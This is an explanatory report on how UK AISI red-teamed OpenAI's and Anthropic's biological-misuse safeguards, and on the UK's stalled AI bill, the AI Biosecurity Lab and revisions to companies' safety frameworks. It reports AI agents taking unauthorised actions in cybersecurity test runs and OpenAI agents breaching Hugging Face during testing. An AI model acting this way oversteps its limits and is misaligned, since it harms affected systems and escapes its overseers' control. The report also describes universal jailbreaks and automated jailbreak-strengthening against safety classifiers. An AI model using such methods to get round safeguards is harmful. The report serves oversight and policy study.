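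Within those limits, the companies gave government testers extensive access. The table shows what each company said it had provided. Anthropic's list includes what it provided to CAISI as well as to UK AISI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Unreleased prototypes | Early versions of its classifiers, then later ones |
| Models | Helpful-only versions | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
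| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, safeguards reports and detailed content policy |
| View of the monitoring | The written reasoning of its monitor models | Classifier scores |
| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily contact at critical times |

An outside tester normally sees only whether the system blocked a request. With access to the monitor's reasoning or the classifier's score, UK AISI could also see how close an attempt came to succeeding and focus on the weakest points.

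### Testing OpenAI's safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the company declared ChatGPT agent to have High capability. The early rounds used o3 and an older version of the safeguards. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system in response, and the testers tried again. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers, some with particular safeguards switched off, so that they could examine one layer at a time.

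Over four rounds, the testers identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven before the agent's launch and would share the updated system with the institute for further testing. At least some of the government's testing of the patched system therefore came after the launch.

The seven attacks show that the early safeguards had serious gaps. OpenAI had put early versions of its safeguards on o3 in April, so its users may have been able to exploit similar weaknesses. But it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether UK AISI attacked the same version that was protecting the public, and the testers had help that the public lacked.

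The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August. By then UK AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI. The fixes fell into several groups:

- OpenAI's engineers changed the product itself. Some of its settings had allowed harmful content to pass without setting off the moderation system.
- They corrected faults in the way the company enforced its policies.
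- They gave some classifiers extra training on the kinds of content they had missed.
- They used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found as a test set, to measure whether the monitor was improving.

Repairing weaknesses was more useful than a pass or fail verdict would have been, because a repair should last if the developer keeps testing for the weakness, while a verdict on a prototype is out of date once the software changes. OpenAI arranged the work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch, which let the testers build up knowledge of the system. The drawback is that OpenAI could sell the model without first having to satisfy UK AISI.

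Overall, UK AISI judged that OpenAI had substantially strengthened the full moderation system during the collaboration. Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many moderation flags while developing one. The institute concluded that ordinary monitoring would probably detect a malicious user doing the same, and that OpenAI would eventually ban them.

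### What the result says about real attackers

The testers found seven universal attacks, but they had special access, so it is hard to infer from their success how much risk the public poses or how many of the attacks an amateur could have found. They could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans accounts so that they could keep working. OpenAI said that some of the failures would be much harder for a malicious user to find, which seems right.

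The experts' later difficulty in breaking the system is also more reassuring because they had special access that let them see inside it. Outsiders with the same skills should struggle more.

But this is only limited reassurance, partly because the testers never faced a ban. The claim that an attacker would lose their account is inferred from the number of flags, and it depends on how reliably OpenAI acts on them. If, hypothetically, each flag had an independent 5% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who set off 50 flags would have about a 92% chance of losing the account. With a 1% chance per flag, the figure would be about 39%. OpenAI did not publish the number of flags or the chance that one leads to a ban, and its two-day enforcement test involved only intensive attackers.

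The public also has far more people than a small team with a few months to test, and no deadline. Finding seven attacks does not show how many were left. OpenAI published only the total, not the number found in each of the four rounds. A fall from four to none, for example, would have suggested that few attacks were left to find. In the testing for GPT-5, UK AISI still found a jailbreak that got past every layer.

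The tests also used OpenAI's definition of biological misuse, and OpenAI supplied the queries for at least part of the work. If OpenAI's policy omits a dangerous kind of help, a test of whether the safeguards follow that policy will probably miss it too. UK AISI has separately measured how much models help novices, and those studies are better evidence about the underlying danger.

The public knows most of this from OpenAI, including the institute's favourable view. In a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute praises the access both companies gave and directs readers to the companies' own accounts, but it gives no scores or list of unsolved problems. The institute has good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish how many serious weaknesses it found and how many remained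 open, as OpenAI partly did.

### Testing Anthropic's safeguards

Less is public about the work on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the collaboration began with consultations and grew into ongoing testing at various stages of model development. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards.

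The government testers found a range of vulnerabilities, including more than one universal jailbreak. Anthropic repaired some weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak exposed a problem with the design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its defences.

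Anthropic's redesign is probably the best public evidence that this testing mattered. Rebuilding part of a safeguard system takes more work than fixing a single bug to show that the company has responded, and Anthropic would have had little reason to do it for a trivial finding. Its own bug bounty had uncovered only one universal jailbreak by the launch of Claude Opus 4, so the government teams contributed something that the bounty's participants had not.

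The institutes also questioned how Anthropic reasoned about risk. They commented on what evidence it should require, how it monitored models after release and how fast it could respond to a new attack. Anthropic said these comments had helped it identify where its assumptions needed more support.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses were found. It also did not say which institute found which, or whether any of the discoveries delayed a release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strong the classifiers were when Claude Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, or how much of the later improvement was due to UK AISI.

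### When the access stopped

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The decision worried officials, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The UK government's Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and other companies.

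At first it was unclear why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently from Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations because it could do sensitive biological and cybersecurity work, but UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. In those tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The runs did not represent normal use, because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and removed some safeguards, but they showed the kind of behaviour Britain could miss if it lost the chance to test a model.

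A likely explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic declined to comment and has not confirmed that this was why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

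Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked about the withheld model at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security.

On 12 October the government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had worked closely with the US to achieve this, and that he was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

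The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it exposed a weakness that the successful tests of 2025 had hidden. UK AISI depended on the goodwill of both the developers and the US government. The developers could stop cooperating, or the US government could ask them to, without giving Britain a reason or a chance to appeal.

A British law probably would not have prevented this completely. A law that applied to models sold in Britain might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. However, Ticong notes that the more widely available Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model and blocks some of the work that Mythos permits. A law could have made testing Fable a condition of selling it in Britain. Anthropic might then have had to choose between delaying its British launch and going against a request from the White House.

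### The promised AI bill

Such a law had been government policy since the July 2024 general election, which Labour won after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim of placing requirements on these developers but included no bill to do so.

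In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within the next year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The practical change would have been limited because the main developers were already sharing their models, but companies could no longer have withdrawn from the agreements, and the institute would have been less exposed to political pressure.

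Ministers then delayed the bill repeatedly. By February 2025 they had put it off, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 Kyle was planning a more comprehensive bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Adding copyright made further delay more likely, because it tied a fairly narrow measure on a few developers to a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. Parliament still had no bill to debate when OpenAI made its declarations that summer.

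Ministers continued to point to the institute instead. In March 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a parliamentary question about whether the government's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. His reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described UK AISI's work with companies and the national security community. It was reasonable to cite the institute, but a company does not have to reduce a risk just because the institute knows about it.

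Burnham took office with the promise still unfulfilled. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a researcher who writes as oliritchie urged him to keep it. The researcher argued that in 2024 the case for regulating the most powerful models rested mostly on what they might one day do, and that models could now do these things. The article's main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities and led the Chancellor to warn banks to prepare for a major incident. The biological declarations support the argument less directly because they were made under uncertainty.

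The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, favoured a more gradual approach. It wanted more money for existing regulators, targeted laws to close known gaps, and a clear timeline for any later bill. Even on this view, the repeated postponements were a failure, because they left companies with no law and no firm assurance that one would not come.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Calls for regulation were also raising doubts about the institute's role, which *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) discusses. An organisation that depends on companies' cooperation has to be careful about criticising them in public, which would make a regulator's job difficult.

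Narayan, by then attending cabinet, set out the government's position in his speech of 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said Britain would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with the early Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed the first four factory inspectors in 1833.

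The comparison supports his view that laws need expert institutions behind them. It also shows that Britain's problem in 2026 was the opposite of its problem in 1833. UK AISI had many more experts than the first factory inspectorate, but the inspectors had laws to enforce, while no law required AI developers to let UK AISI's experts in.

Narayan also argued that no country could deal with AI by itself, partly because developers increasingly release capable models openly, for anyone to copy. This would limit what a British law could do, because people in Britain could still download such models from abroad. The argument is weaker against regulating Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their main models on their own systems and want British customers. The EU had already imposed duties on both companies.

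The security measures the government announced the same day were more modest. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they included "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Narayan also set up a task force to protect government computer systems from AI-driven attacks. None of these measures amounted to the regulation of frontier developers that the manifesto had promised.

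On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date eventually offered fell in a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told him that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The committee was studying AI's effects on business and work, so the dispute had little to do with biological risk and may have been only poor scheduling. But the institute publishes so little about individual models that questions from MPs are one of the few ways to examine its judgment.

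At the end of November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027. His principles included human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. He cited a letter in which UK AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He had still not introduced the domestic law that his party had promised more than two years earlier.

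### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government moved faster on spending. On 24 October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million of support, about a third of it public money. The contributions, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), are:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
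| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biological AI models and technical expertise |

Basecamp Research is a British company that applies AI to the life sciences. The government did not put a value on the contributions from Basecamp Research and Google DeepMind, and it also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

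The headline figure is larger than the lab's cash budget because the two American companies are giving credits, access and support, which cannot pay biologists' salaries or rent a laboratory. Credits may also cost a company less than their stated value, particularly if it has spare computing power. They are still useful to a lab that expects to use AI heavily, and trusted access could let its scientists ask legitimate questions that the ordinary safeguards would block.

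The lab will begin by building tools to detect biological threats earlier and trying to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will work alongside the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for drugs designed by AI.

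This work could reduce the harm from an attack whichever AI model the attacker used, if any, and it would also help against natural outbreaks. Safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT don't protect against a dangerous model from another developer, so there is a good case for funding both kinds of protection.

The announcement does not, however, require developers to test a model for biological risk, add a classifier, report a jailbreak or give UK AISI access before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet their commitments to the lab while weakening the safeguards on their products. The government also described no penalty for companies that fail to deliver their contributions. The lab's access to the best American models could be as fragile as UK AISI's had been a month earlier.

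## Developers without matching safeguards and promises that were revised

Safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT do little to stop an attacker who can get equally good help from another company's model. By August 2025, at least one other company was selling a model that seemed to have about as much biological knowledge. When SecureBio tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, it also ran most of its knowledge benchmarks on Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released on 9 July. Grok 4 scored 45.8% on the text-only virology questions, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5's reasoning model, according to OpenAI's system card.

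That difference is not meaningful, because repeated runs of either model varied by about two or three points. Grok 4 was 3.7 points ahead on molecular biology, 2.3 points behind on human pathogens and 10.2 points behind on World-Class Biology. It outscored the human experts on molecular biology and human pathogens.

Knowledge scores do not measure how much a novice would gain from a model. Grok 4 may also have been weaker on long projects. SecureBio found that other leading models trailed OpenAI's on a long design exercise, though OpenAI's account does not name them. But OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High on fairly similar evidence, and a developer as cautious as OpenAI was that August would probably have put strong biological safeguards on Grok 4.

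### Grok 4's late safeguards

xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, explains. The company had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, but outsiders could not tell what biological tests it had run or what protections it had in place. The safeguards and documents came later:

- **15 July 2025.** xAI had added simple keyword-based filters that blocked some chemical and biological queries, according to an update to *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an independent tester. The tester found that the filters did not stop any of the techniques the post described.
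- **20 August 2025.** Six weeks after the launch, the company published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It describes safeguards that refuse harmful requests, especially those that would make it easier to develop CBRN or cyber weapons.
- **17 November 2025.** xAI introduced a "new and more robust" input filter, a model that screens users' requests, with xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).
- **31 December 2025.** In a new version of its safety framework, xAI (2025) accepted that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to CBRN weapons.
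- **7 April 2026.** The input filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

The April result is an improvement, but direct requests are the easiest kind to catch, and a determined attacker would disguise them. On harmful chat requests of all kinds, Grok 4.20 gave forbidden answers about 1 to 2% of the time when users tried a jailbreak. Its violation rate was 30% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that a model carries out with tools, which is not specific to biology. In the same document, xAI said it would continue to explore real-time safety monitoring, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both been using for about a year.

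xAI now publishes more about biology. The model card for Grok 4.6 has a section on biological and chemical capabilities that includes the Virology Capabilities Test. On a benchmark from the company LatchBio, Grok 4.6 was the best model tested at refusing disguised and hazardous tasks while still completing routine biological work, according to xAI. It was also the only one to score above 50% on both measures. A score just above 50% would leave many failures, so this mostly shows how hard it is for any developer to separate the two kinds of request.

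xAI therefore did adopt safeguards voluntarily, but only after its customers had been using the model for weeks. A rule that applied before release would have mattered most in that period.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind came closest to making a declaration of its own. In August 2025 it reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had enough knowledge to reach an early warning level for help with CBRN weapons. Google sets this level below its capability threshold, and reaching it triggers a response plan. In November 2025 the company reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, was still below the threshold. Google's procedure was similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but unlike them it treated borderline models as below the threshold.

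In February 2025 Meta published a safety framework in which it promised not to release a model that would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and to stop developing one that would "uniquely" enable such an attack. The condition for stopping development is demanding, because a model that made an attack much easier might still not uniquely enable it. In April 2025 Meta made the weights of its Llama 4 models public.

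The main Chinese developers disclosed less. DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of many of their models, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison lists no safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though CAISI is part of a government that competes with China and the test covered many kinds of harm.

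Few developers had measured uplift in people. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for human trials of biological uplift at seven developers and found one, Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial. It found none at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu (now Z.ai). The comparison does not include the novice quizzes that OpenAI published with ChatGPT agent that month.

The institute's overall safety grades that summer were C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C− for Google DeepMind, D for xAI and Meta, and F for Zhipu and DeepSeek. A panel of experts based the grades mostly on public information, so a company that did good work in private would score badly. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI rules. Still, the panel considered the two top-graded companies, which had acted most cautiously on biology, only average overall.

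### Why classifiers and bans cannot protect public weights

Classifiers and account bans work only if each request passes through computers that the developer controls, as requests to Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models do. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. That copy has no classifier unless the person running it adds one, and there is no account to ban. That person can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. If the developer later discovers a weakness, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall existing copies. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can still screen their requests, though an attacker can avoid that company.

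The remaining protections are inside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, calls these capability limitation mitigations. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use "unlearning" methods that try to remove specific knowledge afterwards. The advantage of both is that every copy of the weights includes the protection. But someone with the right data may be able to teach the model what the developer removed, and filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate biologists.

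Open models have large benefits too. Researchers can study them, and a hospital can use one without sending its data to an outside company. The case for restricting an open model therefore depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already get.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem when it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It had already written in its Preparedness Framework that tests should approximate what an attacker could extract from a model, and had given fine-tuning as an example for models with public weights.

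OpenAI had reused filters from an earlier model to remove some hazardous CBRN material from the training data. It then simulated a well-funded attacker by trying to produce the most dangerous version of the larger model it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the model to stop refusing and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make it as good as possible at biological threat tasks. The model could browse the web during this training.

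The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights.

This was a much more serious test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but it has two limits. First, OpenAI used o3 as its benchmark for a model below High in the same week that it labelled GPT-5 High, and GPT-5 was no better than o3 at biology. The comparison is reassuring only if gpt-oss was clearly weaker than both. Second, every later developer could also argue that its model adds little to existing open models, and a series of such releases could make a capable model available to everyone, even if each seemed harmless compared with the last.

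### Anthropic's policy edits in spring 2025

Companies that adopted safeguards could also change the rules that required them. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the two months before it released Claude Opus 4.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security controls had to stop. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

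Anthropic explains in its changelog that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It says few employees would be able to steal the weights, so they do not change the overall risk much. This is plausible if an insider sells the weights to one buyer, but less convincing if the insider posts them online, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also looks bad because Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, though it may have reconsidered the threat in good faith.

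The other dispute was over the next safety level, ASL-4. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was sensible because it is harder for a company to bend rules to suit a model if it wrote the rules before it had the model.

When Claude Opus 4 launched under ASL-3, Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the 2023 policy had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that the new policy described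 none in comparable detail.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had followed its own amendment process, in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company accountable. It had also explained the decision in its changelog for 31 March 2025, writing that defining each level's evaluations in advance "would add unnecessary complexity" and that it would instead reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. But Anthropic mentioned only the new commitment in the summary on its version history page, so readers had to open the changelog or a marked-up copy of the policy to learn that it had dropped the old one.

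Another defence, technically available but weak, is that Anthropic never had to keep the old promise because it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 really needed ASL-3. If a precautionary label did not count as reaching a level, a company could postpone its obligations for as long as its tests remained inconclusive.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI also loosened its wording before its declarations. Under the first Preparedness Framework, it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The second version, of April 2025, allows the release of a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the original limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A provision about competitors is newer and more important.

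The clause applies if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability (Critical is OpenAI's top level) without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and shares information to show it is still more protective than the rival.

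The limit on overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless, since one more model without safeguards adds little risk when several already exist. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets only a relative minimum. If a rival blocked 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle cut its rate from 95% to 50% and still be far more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then use OpenAI's new level as its reference point.

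Public acknowledgement is probably the strongest of the conditions, because announcing weaker protections against biological weapons would hurt a company. There is some evidence that such restraints work. In August 2025, OpenAI could plausibly have used the clause because of Grok 4, which had scores close to GPT-5's and thin safeguards, but it still put its full biological safeguards on GPT-5. OpenAI would also have struggled to confirm rigorously that Grok 4 was High when it could not confirm this for its own model.

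Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, describes the second version as better organised than the first but criticises it for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards. The critique argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because nearly any level of protection could satisfy it.

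### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced most of its policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic has since amended the policy four times, most recently on 8 July among the versions compared here.

| | Before (May 2025) | Now (July 2026) |
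|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against novices making biological weapons | Required if Anthropic cannot rule out the threshold | "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections |
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay in two specified situations, and "strongly consider" pausing in others |
| More dangerous capability levels | Required safeguard levels, mostly undefined | Plans for Anthropic, and separate recommendations for the industry |
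| Public account of risk | Overviews of internal reports | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside review | Yearly check on procedure | The same, plus review of the reasoning in some Risk Reports |

Anthropic has kept most of its promise on the biological risk behind the 2025 declaration. It commits to classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls. It may change the details but says the measures will remain at least as robust. The threshold, which previously also included nuclear and radiological weapons, now covers only chemical and biological weapons.

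Anthropic's promises get weaker at the next level, which covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to share its findings on the main threats with policymakers. For the industry as a whole, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, and security roughly at SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own. There is a large difference between what it thinks safety requires and what it promises to do, though publishing that difference is unusually candid for a company.

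The change to Anthropic's commitment to pause drew the most attention. The company had written in its first policy that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety measures fell behind, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024, Anthropic had reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

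Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment only in two situations, both involving models that could transform AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has not yet matched them. The present most resembles a situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it does not promise to.

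### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite.

Anthropic found the thresholds much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result was a weak argument for action.

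The political climate had also turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on safety had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND says its highest security level is "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

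The argument behind all of this is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic slightly exaggerates how rigid its old policy was. It writes that the policy required acceptable risk regardless of what other developers did, but the 2025 version already let Anthropic invoke an exception if rivals were dangerous. The new policy doesn't require an automatic pause by default, so Anthropic no longer needs an exception to avoid one.

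Many people had relied on the stronger reading, that the policy bound Anthropic to pause on its own. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, it had been easy to get that impression, and Anthropic was responsible for it. One participant wrote that employees had told him so explicitly more than a dozen times and had invited him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

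That last conclusion goes too far. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards because of the old policy, and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The revised policy also added useful checks. An outside reviewer of a Risk Report sees a version with few or no redactions and can publish disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning, whereas the old yearly review covered only procedure. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewer.

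### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two immediate causes, neither of them biological: OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023, and models were approaching levels that had been hypothetical then.

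OpenAI's old framework focused on what a model could do after public release, but the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during training or testing. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

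Astra also tested the existing promises. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and stopped many Astra projects until they met a new security standard. Other work on Astra continued under that standard. This was arguably consistent with the promise, since OpenAI was specifying controls as it went, but a reader might have expected a complete halt.

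OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model under the existing framework and described stronger safeguards for its release. At the end of the month, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release.

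The biological rules appear to have changed little. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability. It is less clear who enforces the rules inside the company. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

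OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation is convenient for regulators, but it may make the voluntary promises less durable. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so a company may be able to put its more ambitious promises in a different document, where it can revise them with less legal risk.

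### When it is reasonable to change the rules

Companies reply that the first rules for a new technology will contain mistakes, and that it would be foolish not to correct them. Two of Anthropic's revisions support this argument. Its first policy required a full round of testing every three months, which led staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones, so the company extended the interval to six months. It also dropped fixed evaluations because the most accurate tests kept changing. Outsiders who want evidence-based policy have little reason to object to such revisions.

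The reply is much weaker when the new information is about the drawbacks of keeping a promise rather than the danger it was meant to address. Nothing Anthropic reported in February 2026 suggested that an inadequately protected model had become safer to train. It had learned that rivals were moving fast and that governments would not force them to stop. A promise to pause was supposed to withstand those pressures, which were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic may still be right that pausing while rivals continued would do more harm than good. If so, its mistake was making a promise that it would not want to keep under those pressures.

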